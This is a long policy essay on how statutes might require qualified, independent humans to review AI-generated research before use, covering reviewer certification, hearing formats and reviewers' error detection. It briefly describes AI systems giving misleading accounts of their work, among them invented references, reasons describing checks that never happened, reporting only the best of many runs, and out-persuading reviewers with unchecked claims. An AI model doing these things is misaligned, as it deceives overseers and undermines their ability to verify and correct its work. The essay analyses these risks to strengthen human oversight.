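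The answers have to be the reviewer's own. In November 2026 a lawyer in an employment case answered nearly all of the judge's questions by reading an AI tool's answers off his phone. The judge, Nancy Rosenstengel of the federal court in East St Louis, Illinois, found him "almost entirely dependent" on the tool, according to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*. He was a lawyer with a client, so checking his credentials would not have revealed this. Bodkin and colleagues sensibly propose that auditors may use AI to find material and learn about it, but must rely on their own understanding when they question people and justify their conclusions.

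The Caltrans memo says that an engineer may sign plans that include work outside the engineer's full competence, if a competent person prepared them. This exception is reasonable for a bridge engineer whose plans include some lighting, but it would be dangerous for AI-generated research. A statistician could approve a toxicology study on the grounds that the AI system is competent in toxicology, which is what the hearing is supposed to find out. The statute should require competence in every field on which the result depends, and a second reviewer where one person can't supply it. Utah's law on seals, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, suggests how to divide the work. In one class of case, it requires the engineer to thoroughly review the portion of the plans for which they are responsible, and to correct it before it goes to a building official or a client.

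Sealing plans without this kind of control is a disciplinary violation in California. *Default Decision and Order*, from BPELSG, the state's licensing board for engineers, records that an engineer in Yucaipa submitted plans with gross errors for a project called Walnut Estates and had not adequately supervised the design. The city could see those errors. An engineer who stamps sound plans without reading them commits the same violation, but probably nobody will ever know, because there are no errors to reveal it.

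Two other regimes certify the person in advance. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a drug manufacturer in the EU must have a Qualified Person, who certifies in a register that each batch was made and checked as the law and the product's authorisation require. The Qualified Person normally needs a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject and two years' experience with a licensed manufacturer. Officials can verify these qualifications in minutes, and the approach works well enough when everything the person certifies is of the same kind. It would work less well for a laboratory that submits both protein designs and changes to training methods.

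The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires more of reactor operators, who must pass a written examination and an operating test to be licensed for a particular plant. This is closer to what a high-tier reviewer needs, because it tests what people can do. But the examiners know the right answers. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such regimes certify people's understanding of systems whose principles are well known, while much about advanced AI models is still poorly understood. An examination for research reviewers would be better if it tested method. For example, examiners could give candidates a study in which some of the test data had leaked into the training data and see whether they notice.

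### Independence and authority

The Qualified Person works for the manufacturer, as an employee or a contractor, and the client pays the engineer. Both regimes accept this dependence and rely on the professional's concern for their own standing to counter it, since someone who signs off on a bad employer's work may be unable to work elsewhere. Personal liability also discourages them from signing. These safeguards depend partly on there being other employers. A pharmacist who refuses to certify a batch can look for a job at hundreds of companies, while a specialist in frontier model training may have four or five to choose from.

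Ethics boards address independence through their choice of members. Under the Common Rule, as Jordan summarises it, a board needs at least five members of varying backgrounds, including a community representative with no other tie to the institution, and must exclude anyone whose conflict of interest would prevent a fair review. A mixed board is good at raising questions that specialists forget to ask, such as who would be harmed if the result were wrong, but much less useful for finding a coding error in a 90-page analysis. A single outsider on a board of five can also lose every vote. Federal guidelines for biosafety committees, which Jordan takes as the main model for an AI research board, have long specified two outside members.

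A simpler rule for a hearing is that nobody with a stake in the outcome may vote. People with a stake could still give evidence, which matters because the people who produced a contribution usually understand it best. The Common Rule similarly lets a board member with a conflict of interest provide information when the board requests it.

Ethics boards are also a good model for authority. University officials can't approve a study that the board has refused, though they can turn down one it has approved. Similarly, a drug manufacturer can't lawfully release a batch without a Qualified Person's certificate. Comprehension audits would be weaker. When a team fails an audit, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, but Bodkin and colleagues leave enforcement to the company's own engineering and research leaders while the auditors monitor compliance. If those leaders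 delay, the auditors can only report it. A statute should instead bar the work from going ahead without the reviewer's approval, so that the reviewer doesn't have to take any action to stop it.

A reviewer may also have authority but not use it. In *Hill v. Workday*, a discrimination case, a judge fined a lawyer over the supervision of a subordinate who had misused AI. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* quotes the judge on supervisors who neither draft nor sign a filing but stay on the record and "fail to question the accuracy of defective pleadings". Laboratories will be tempted to list a famous scientist as a reviewer in the same way, so the hearing record should name only people who examined the contribution.

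### Employees, contractors, private bodies and officials

Four kinds of people could do the work. Nobody appears to have compared them directly, so the entries below are judgements.

| Reviewer | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The submitter's employees | Usually the best | Complete | Weak, because the submitter controls pay and promotion | Low |
| Outside experts whom the submitter pays | Good within their own field | As much as the submitter grants | Doubtful if they want more work | Moderate |
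| Accredited private bodies | Good if they can recruit | Good after a long introduction | Depends on who chooses and pays them | High |
| Public officials | Uneven, because industry can pay more | As much as the statute compels | Strong towards the submitter, weaker towards ministers | High |

Employees are the obvious choice for the low tier, because a hearing on a dashboard chart doesn't justify bringing in an outsider and a biased decision does little harm. Employees from a separate part of the organisation could also handle much of the medium tier. They are less suitable for the high tier, because a refusal there may delay a product worth more than the reviewer will earn in a lifetime, and both the reviewer and their colleagues know this.

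The submitter picks the individual outside experts and can stop using them, so they are less independent than they appear. Accredited bodies have the same weakness on a larger scale. Bodkin and colleagues warn that an external auditor may depend on a laboratory for revenue or for continued access to its models, which a research group needs even if it audits for free. They also describe the market of independent organisations with deep expertise in frontier AI as new and relatively small, with only a few laboratories as customers. With so few customers available, an audit firm has a strong financial reason to keep each one.

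Officials avoid the commercial problem, but they are harder to recruit, and a minister who wants a national champion to succeed can pressure them. On balance, accredited private reviewers look best for the high tier, provided a public body chooses and pays them. Bodkin and colleagues likewise regard mandatory external audits, in which the laboratory can't select the auditor, as a strong protection against conflicts of interest.

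### Selection and payment

If submitters choose their own reviewers, they will look for lenient ones. A study sponsor that gets a refusal from an ethics board, or expects one, may take the study to another board, which is called board shopping. Boards differ enough to make this worthwhile. In an undercover test by US congressional investigators, one commercial board approved a fictitious study that two others had rejected. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews, but it dropped the proposal in 2006, partly because it had little evidence that board shopping was common.

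Submitters can improve their chances of getting a flawed contribution approved by trying several boards. Suppose each board has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance of at least one approval is 49 percent with three boards (1 − 0.8³) and 67 percent with five. The true figures would be somewhat lower, because boards tend to miss the same things, but even a strict system will let through many flawed contributions if later boards aren't told about earlier refusals. A refused contribution should go back to the same reviewers, or to new ones who can see the first decision.

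Random assignment deals with the first attempt as well. The regulator would keep a register of qualified reviewers, remove those with conflicts and draw from the rest. Submitters would pay a fixed fee into a fund, which would pay reviewers the same amount whether they allowed or refused the action. The NCEES model for engineering boards is similar, with fees and other non-tax revenue going into a dedicated account that supports the whole board. Reviewers as a group would still benefit from more hearings, but no submitter could reward a particular reviewer.

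The recusal rule needs to be broader than the one Bodkin and colleagues propose, which covers auditors who contributed to the work or supervised it. A reviewer who owns shares in the submitter, worked there last year or is negotiating for a job there also has an obvious interest in the outcome. So does a reviewer who works for a competitor, although that reviewer would be tempted to refuse approval.

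Reviewers should rotate from time to time, because those who see the same team every week come to like and trust it. But Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors go through the same kind of onboarding as new technical staff and stay with a developer for an extended period, because an outsider can't judge code without knowing the systems around it. Replacing half of the reviewers each year, rather than all of them at once, would keep some of that knowledge.

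None of this works if the pool of reviewers is too small. Suppose 40 people in a country understand a certain training technique well enough to review it, but 25 of them work for AI developers and another nine advise a developer or own shares in one, leaving six. If the example laboratory submits four such contributions a month and each needs two reviewers, those six people will fill eight places a month. The laboratory will know all their names within months, and random selection will do little to make the choice of reviewers unpredictable.

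The practical answer is probably to let conflicted specialists advise and to give the votes to unconflicted people from neighbouring fields. The voters would understand the details less well, and they would have to judge whether a specialist might be slanting the advice. Requiring a fully independent specialist would avoid both problems, but in some fields it would stop anything from ever going ahead.

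### Whether competent reviewers will last

Everything so far depends on having enough people who can review AI-generated research. Most of today's experts learned their trade before AI systems could do the work for them, and their successors may not get the same practice.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on this. The 52 participants programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio, then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

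According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation and unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.01). It was largest on the debugging questions, which are the most similar to a reviewer's work. Using AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

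Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent. Four who kept asking it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts scored 65 percent, and two who generated code first and then questioned the assistant about it scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

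The study lasted about an hour and concerned people learning something new, so it can't show that experienced researchers lose skills they already have. It also didn't use agents, which Shen and Tamkin expect would do more harm because people using them spend less time thinking about what to ask.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses for the web. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only short generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users produced more accurate websites but did much worse on questions about their own code. Among them, students with weaker backgrounds submitted code as accurate as that of stronger students but understood it less. A candidate's past AI-assisted work is therefore poor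 evidence of competence, and the regulator has to examine the candidate directly.

Whoever tests candidates also has to watch them, because people told to work without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. About a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

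There is less evidence about experienced people. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software developers, found that respondents read less documentation, used debuggers less and reviewed other people's code less when they worked with AI. They also lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do, but reported finding and fixing about as many bugs. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code himself. He is only one person, but he works at the kind of organization where lawmakers would hope to find reviewers.

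A judge has raised the same concern in law. In *Hill v. Foundation Media*, a copyright case in New York, Judge Arun Subramanian asked the defendant's lead counsel whether unchecked AI use explained certain quotations and a citation in a brief. On 29 September 2026 he declined to impose sanctions but called the episode a "wakeup call". Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the order, reports his warning that young lawyers who rely too heavily on AI may never learn the craft properly, and that clients would eventually suffer. One remedy he suggested was for lawyers to write the first draft without AI. Duane Morris describes the risk as circular, because firms rely on people to catch AI's errors while removing the work that teaches people to recognise them.

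The order's remarks on training are advisory and express a judge's opinion rather than a finding. Some of his colleagues have acted on similar concerns. *'Read The Cases'* (Steele, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Connecticut bars his interns from using generative AI at all and his clerks from using it for legal research. Judge Jesse Furman, also in New York, raised the opposite concern in January 2026, saying that lawyers may one day commit malpractice by *not* using AI, according to Semafor's *New York judge flips the AI malpractice debate* (2026).

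Furman may well be right about practice, but people can use a tool at work and still train without it. Reactor operators again offer a precedent. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts at the controls every quarter. Research reviewers could likewise spend a few days each quarter doing research in their field without AI. That would take time away from hearings and wouldn't produce new experts. To train new experts, laboratories and universities would have to keep some junior work that machines could do faster. A reviewer statute can do little to preserve that work beyond paying for training places out of the hearing fees.

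### A standard for each tier

The periods in the following draft are guesses that a regulator should be able to change.

1. For a low-tier contribution, the reviewer must be able to explain its method and result without AI assistance, and must not have worked on it or supervised anyone who did. The reviewer may be an employee of the submitter.

2. For a medium-tier contribution, the reviewer must also have passed a supervised examination, without AI, in the contribution's main field within the past four years. An employee may act only if the team that produced the contribution has no say over their pay or promotion, and may not review the same team for more than two years in a row.

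3. For a high-tier contribution, the regulator must draw at least two reviewers at random from a public register and pay them from a common fund. Between them they must have passed such an examination, within the past two years, in every field on which the result depends. Each must have spent at least five days in the past quarter on research without AI. Nobody may act who has worked for, advised or held shares in the submitter or a direct competitor in the past three years. Where too few specialists meet these conditions, the regulator may appoint reviewers from neighbouring fields, and a specialist with a declared conflict may advise them but not vote.

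4. In every tier, nobody in the submitter's organisation may overrule a refusal.

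## Choosing the form of the hearing

A statute that defines who may review must also specify what the reviewer has to do. The least demanding option is a signature. The others are a written review, an oral examination of the people responsible for the contribution, a panel vote, and an adversarial hearing, in which someone is assigned to argue against the research. Nobody appears to have tried all five on the same work, so the entries below are judgements.

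| Form | What it can establish | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who takes responsibility | Whether that person looked at anything | Minutes |
| Written review | What the reviewer checked and concluded | Whether anyone at the submitter understands the work | Hours or days for one person |
| Oral examination | Whether the people responsible understand the work | Mistakes that those people understand and defend | About a week of examiners' time |
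| Panel vote | Whether several reviewers agree | A flaw outside every member's field | A written review for each member, plus a meeting |
| Adversarial hearing | Whether the research survives a determined attack | A flaw that the opponent lacks the skill to find | The highest, because two sides prepare and others decide |

### What it means to hear

American courts have had to decide whether an official who never looked at the evidence has held a hearing. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), concerned fees for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. A federal statute let the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order in June 1933. The firms that charged the fees sued, alleging that the Secretary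 had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

The court held that if this was true, there had been no hearing, because "the one who decides must hear." The order included a statement that the Secretary had carefully considered the entire record, but the court refused to treat that as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy the statute just by making the claim. A reviewer's signature under the words "I have examined this contribution" deserves the same caution.

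The court allowed an examiner to take evidence for the Secretary and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, and argument could be oral or written. But the person who made the findings had to consider and appraise the evidence for them. A reviewer of AI-generated research could likewise have assistants rerun the code and check the references, provided the reviewer then studied what they found. A summary by the AI system that did the research can't replace the assistants' work, because it comes from the side seeking approval.

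When the case returned two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court voided the order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938) because the firms had not had a fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them. In a research hearing, this would mean showing the submitter any serious objection before refusing permission.

The Secretary then set new rates for the disputed period, and the firms' lawyers questioned him at trial about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In 1941 the U.S. Supreme Court said he should never have faced those questions, just as a judge should not. The court has since allowed exceptions, chiefly where there is strong evidence of bad faith or the official left no formal findings.

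A reviewer who decides without considering the evidence has not held a hearing, but under these rulings a challenger usually can't prove this by questioning the reviewer. The questions the court disapproved of in 1941 even included how much of the material the reviewer had read. The rulings concern federal officials and may not protect a private reviewer, so the statute should itself specify what reviewers can be asked. It could require them to tell an inspector what they examined and for how long, without making them defend in court the weight they gave to each piece of evidence.

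The hearing should also leave a record that includes the files the reviewer opened, the analyses they reran, the questions they asked and the answers they got. These details would be hard to reconstruct years later, and the stockyards litigation had lasted eleven years by the 1941 decision.

### Signatures, written reviews and votes

A signature alone is not a hearing, and neither is a manager's click on "approve". For a low-tier contribution such as a new dashboard chart, it could be enough for the reviewer to write and sign two or three sentences about what they checked. This takes little effort and gives an inspector a statement to test.

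A written review does more, but scientific peer review shows its limits. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked how reliably a reviewer can judge, at the time of the decision, ten common criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines. Only completeness of reporting could be judged relatively reliably. Four criteria, including novelty and importance, could not be judged dependably. Technical soundness, adequacy of method and reproducibility fell in between, because a reviewer can find some errors but deeper ones may stay hidden for years.

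Judging a finding at a hearing is easier than reviewing it for a journal in one respect, because nobody needs to decide whether it is novel or exciting. But someone still has to decide whether it is sound, and a written review may get that wrong without anyone noticing.

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues argue that one poorly supported judgement can still sway the outcome, because early opinions may anchor later ones and negative opinions may carry extra weight. They propose that a second person check that a consequential judgement is clear and supported by evidence before the decision-makers see it. Their position paper is about computer science conferences, where the usual worry is that a good paper will be unfairly rejected. At a hearing, an unsupported approval is more dangerous than an unsupported refusal, so the second person should check the reasons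 for allowing a contribution at least as carefully as the reasons for refusing it.

The voting rule also matters. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each has a 50 percent chance of catching a certain flaw. If two votes are enough to allow the contribution, the panel will let the flaw through half the time, as often as a single reviewer would. If all three must vote to allow it, the flaw gets through one time in eight. But if each reviewer also objects to sound work one time in ten, requiring unanimity will hold up 27 percent of sound contributions, compared with about 3 percent under majority voting.

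Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so unanimity would catch fewer flaws than the calculation suggests. But the calculation also ignores that a member who finds a flaw can show it to the others. A sensible rule would have members write down their conclusions separately before they talk, much as the EU's two-person check on biometric matches requires separate verification. Any specific objection backed by evidence should then block approval until the other members have answered it in writing, but a vague objection should not.

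### Examining the people responsible

A result can look sound in a written review even if nobody at the organisation that submitted it understands it. Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues propose for the leading AI developers, test directly whether people there understand the result, much as a thesis defence does.

1. Auditors follow the laboratory's work and choose contributions within a fixed budget. They take some at random and others because the work is important or new, or because people seem to have paid it little attention. They study the code, the experiments and the decision records before they tell the team. If they conclude that a meeting is unnecessary, they explain why in a screening report, which cannot fail anyone. They can't skip a meeting on work that the random draw selected.

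2. The laboratory names the people who will attend, and the auditors compare the names with the record of who did the work. They can call in someone who is missing and disregard someone who had no part in it. The meeting must follow too soon for the team to acquire understanding that it lacked. If it doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold.

3. At the meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say so if they learned something only after finishing the work. The auditors repeat answers back to confirm that they have understood them, then ask more.

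4. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the way the software behaves and the process that led to it. For the key findings and the analysis of results, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. Different people may answer different questions, as long as at least one of them can deal with each important aspect.

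5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for repairing a gap in a less critical area. One critical gap is enough for a failure.

6. After a failure, the laboratory pauses the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use. An executive takes charge of the remedy, and the auditors check it before the pause ends. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory must withdraw the affected releases.

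7. The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. It can then appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the original meeting so that an appeal doesn't buy time to study. The pause continues in the meantime.

Staff may try to cram, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that the short notice leaves little time for it, that auditors can depart from their agenda to probe a rehearsed answer, and that staff have less reason to cheat because a failure can't count against them in a performance review.

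The submitter asks for the hearing and knows roughly when it will happen, so it can cram more easily than it could for a surprise audit. That matters less at a hearing, because auditors want to know whether people understood the work when they approved it, as a sign of how the laboratory normally operates, while a hearing is meant to make sure that someone understands the work before anyone uses it. A team that spends a week learning what its agents did has achieved that, provided the reviewer's questions go deep enough to expose memorised answers.

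The lowest of the three depths exempts the inner workings of models. This answers another objection, that nobody could pass because nobody fully understands modern AI models. The exemption is reasonable because a researcher can know which data went into a model, how the test worked and what went wrong along the way without being able to explain the model's every response.

A more serious limitation is that a team can pass with a wrong result. The grading rubric does not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension and leaves them to the auditors' recommendations, so researchers who can clearly explain a badly designed experiment would pass. The required depths of understanding also suit a hearing poorly, because the team must know more about the software than about the findings. If a hospital wants to adopt a dose that an AI system worked out, somebody should understand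 the finding and its analysis deeply, and the reviewer must decide separately whether they are correct.

Nobody has yet run a comprehension audit at a frontier laboratory, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rubrics immature. They suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 hours from laboratory staff, excluding onboarding. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, examining all 50 of the example laboratory's monthly high-tier contributions would take around 2,300 hours a month, or fourteen full-time auditors. The pilot would also test whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90 percent of the time. But if it found few gaps, no one could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked weak questions.

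### How much understanding is enough

An oral examination needs a pass mark. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a general minimum called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the least understanding of a task that a person must retain to oversee an AI system's work on it and answer for the result. They use the term "empty oversight" for cases below that level, where the person still has a role in the procedure but can no longer govern the system.

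The threshold is well short of being able to do the work by hand. A software developer needn't remember a programming language's syntax, but must be able to reason about how the program could fail and which conditions must always hold. A doctor may rely on AI for a diagnosis, but must be able to list plausible alternatives, notice contradictions and recognise when a case needs to go further. Lin and colleagues sum up these abilities as verification, reconstruction (working out which assumption failed when something goes wrong) and awareness of limits.

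These abilities are easy to test with questions. If an agent finds that replacing 20 percent of the training data would improve the laboratory's next model, a reviewer could ask the team what result would have convinced them that the replacement didn't help, which assumption they would examine first if the new model turned out worse, and on what kinds of task nobody has tested the change. Someone who has only read the agent's summary may recite it accurately and still be unable to answer. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish reading an explanation from being able to produce it under pressure.

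Reviewers need this understanding as well. Training them to resist automation bias is useful but not enough, because a reviewer who distrusts every AI system may still be unable to find the fault in a particular analysis.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often fails suddenly, because AI assistance hides missing knowledge until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they support it with a schematic drawing, not measurements. If they are right, an average score across topics would be misleading, because a team that knows nine topics well could still be helpless when something goes wrong in the tenth. That is a good reason to fail a team over one critical gap. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Lin and colleagues recommend periodic checks without AI but do not describe an audit process that can stop the work.

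### Giving someone the job of objecting

In the forms discussed so far, the reviewer has to find the flaws in a contribution. An adversarial hearing gives that task to a separate person, who has the same access and a reason to look hard.

The best-known plan of this kind is the Science Court. Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed an institution for scientific judgement in 1967, and a presidential task force that he chaired developed the idea in 1976. Advocates for each side of a public controversy would present evidence and cross-examine one another before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would publish its conclusions on the disputed facts and leave policy to elected officials. For example, it might rule on what a chemical does to laboratory animals but not on whether to ban the chemical.

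The federal government never established the court. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, because choosing which facts to try already favours one side. They also feared that an official verdict would make unsettled science look settled, and that a courtroom contest would reward participants more for winning than for finding out what was true.

Some of these objections are weaker for a research hearing. The question is narrower, since the panel decides only whether one contribution is sound enough for one stated use. How much risk to accept is still a value judgement, but the panel makes it openly and with statutory authority. A later panel can decide differently on new evidence.

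An opponent who wants to win may still overwhelm the panel with trivial complaints, and one who doesn't believe in the objections may present them half-heartedly. The statute could limit the opponent to three objections, each supported by evidence, and provide a bonus for each flaw the reviewers confirm. Bonuses would tempt opponents to exaggerate, so the reviewers would have to reject weak objections readily.

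The opponent's fee should come from the common fund that pays high-tier reviewers, because a submitter who paid the opponent directly would hire a gentle critic. A competent opponent would probably need as much preparation as an auditor does, so an adversarial hearing could cost twice as much as an oral examination. That expense is hard to justify except where a flaw could do serious, irreversible harm.

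### When the better persuader wins

Good arguers have an advantage in oral and adversarial hearings, and AI systems now argue very well. A submitter could have an AI system write the case, or let the system that did the research answer the reviewer's questions. If the argument persuades the reviewer to give way without testing the evidence, the hearing has failed even though everyone followed the procedure.

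*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

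The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

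The accuracy of those claims mattered little, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when their partner was wrong, as their sense that the partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of false claims (*r* = 0.05). At ten minutes per claim, a reviewer would need about six hours to check 37 claims and two hours to check 12.

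A technical hearing differs from the study's setting in ways that should help the reviewer. The participants were members of the public, recruited online. They spent a median of 14 minutes discussing political positions, which facts alone can't settle. Nobody argued the opposing case, and participants didn't have to justify a decision afterwards. A reviewer has specialist training, access to the data and more time, and must put their name to the decision. Knowledge of the issue reduced AI's lead over human persuaders, but only from 7.0 points to 5.4. The study therefore doesn't show that AI can persuade an expert to approve a flawed experiment, but it gives good reason not to assume that experts are immune.

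The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. This would help little at a hearing, where the reviewer decides within days and the submitter may act that same afternoon.

Telling reviewers that an AI system wrote the submission is fair, but it probably won't protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Reviewers would be better protected if they examined the data and methods and recorded a provisional view before reading the submitter's argument. Anyone who then changes that view should have to identify the evidence that changed it.

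Limiting the volume of material would also help. The submitter could list the claims on which approval depends, with the evidence for each, and the reviewer could ignore everything else. People should answer for the submitter at the oral stage, because an AI system that answers live can produce claims faster than anyone can check them. AI would still have some influence, since people can rehearse arguments that an AI system wrote.

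An assigned opponent would argue against the research, but a person working alone might lose to an AI-written submission because it is better presented. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results, even though they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The opponent should therefore be free to prepare with AI from a developer other than the one submitting the research. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue, so using a developer's own model to challenge that developer's research would be risky. Nobody seems to have tested any of these precautions in a technical hearing.

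### Written reasons

When US federal agencies decide a matter after a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act already requires them to state their findings and the reasons for them on every material issue. The Supreme Court had said in its 1936 *Morgan* decision that findings must include the basic facts needed to support the agency's order.

Written reasons are especially useful because of the 1941 ruling, since a challenger who can't ask what went through a reviewer's mind can at least compare the reasons with the evidence. The reasons must be specific enough for somebody else to check, such as "I recalculated the error rate from the raw records of 1,000 test cases and got 3.1 percent, against the reported 3.0." A reason like "The method is sound and the results support the conclusion" is too general, because it could describe almost any contribution.

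For each claim that the decision depends on, the reasons should say what the reviewer examined and found. They should also state the strongest objection and explain why it did or did not prevail. Refusals need reasons too, or the submitter won't know what to fix. But an AI system can write convincing reasons in seconds, including an account of checks that never took place, so the reviewer should have to explain the reasons aloud, without AI, if an inspector asks.

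A low-tier contribution would need only the signed statement of what the reviewer checked. Medium-tier work should get a written review with reasons, and the reviewer should be able to question the team if the documents leave doubts. In the high tier, the reviewers should always question the team, and they should write their conclusions separately before they confer. An assigned opponent should join only where a mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm, as with a first dose in humans. Most high-tier research in the example laboratory would not meet that test, because the laboratory could retrain a flawed model, though at considerable expense, if it found the flaw before release.

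## What reviewers catch and miss when they examine AI-generated research

Even a qualified reviewer in a well-designed hearing may miss a serious flaw. When researchers planted major errors in medical papers, journal reviewers found about three in ten. A hearing could catch more, partly because the reviewer can demand the data and code, which journals rarely supply. But some errors will get past any examination that ends before anyone uses the research.

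### The examination, in order

Suppose the example laboratory's agent has run an experiment to support its proposal to replace 20 percent of the training data. A small model trained on the old data failed 15 percent of 1,000 test tasks. The same model trained on the new data failed 12 percent.

The reviewer should start by writing down the claim and the proposed use in a sentence each, because the use often goes further than the claim. Here the claim is about a small model and 1,000 tasks, but the laboratory wants to apply it to training its next main model. Experts can get even the claim wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, objected at once, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a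 GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, which was useful but not a breakthrough.

Next, the reviewer should trace each important number back to the data and code that produced it. In this case they would ask who wrote the 1,000 tasks and whether any of them also appear in the replacement data. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on mistakes in published statistics, says that journal reviewers seldom have the data or the code and wouldn't realistically have time to check them. A statute can solve the access problem by giving reviewers a right to see both.

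Checking the sources means confirming that each cited work exists and supports the sentence that cites it. Reviewers at leading conferences don't reliably check even that the works exist. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at the AI conference NeurIPS and the computer security conference USENIX Security contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented. A false reference shows that nobody looked it up, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Software could do most of this checking before the hearing and leave the reviewer to deal with the references it can't find.

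Reviewers have a harder time spotting relevant work that a submission omits. When OpenAI announced a set of mathematical results in August 2026, critics complained that its press release had left out two recent papers on one of the problems, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. A reviewer would have needed to know the field to notice the omission.

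The reviewer can't repeat everything, so they should rerun the step that, if wrong, would most undermine the claim. For the training data, that might mean recalculating both failure rates from the raw answers and training the small model again from a different random starting point. The 3-point gap is about twice its standard error of 1.5 points, so it's probably real but could be luck.

The likelihood that the gain came from luck depends on what else the agent tried. Suppose it tested 40 data mixtures and reported only the best. Even if none were better than the old data, the chance that at least one would show a gain this large is about 64 percent (1 − 0.975⁴⁰, treating the tests as independent). The reviewer therefore needs the log of every run. Human researchers also drop failed experiments, but they usually remember running them, whereas an agent can run 40 overnight without anyone at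 the laboratory knowing.

Finally, the reviewer should ask what would show the claim to be false, and run the easiest test that could do so. For example, the team might agree to withdraw the proposal if the gain disappears on tasks written by a different group. They should agree to this before seeing the result, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason why the test didn't count.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

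The best evidence on reviewers comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately added errors to a paper. *The Peer Review Process* reports that Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper in 1998, and no reviewer found more than five.

Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in 2008, with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They took three reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and planted nine major and five minor errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* puts the number of reviewers invited at 607. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each report, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 major errors. The standard deviation for the lowest average was 1.9, so some reviewers found most of the errors while others found almost none.

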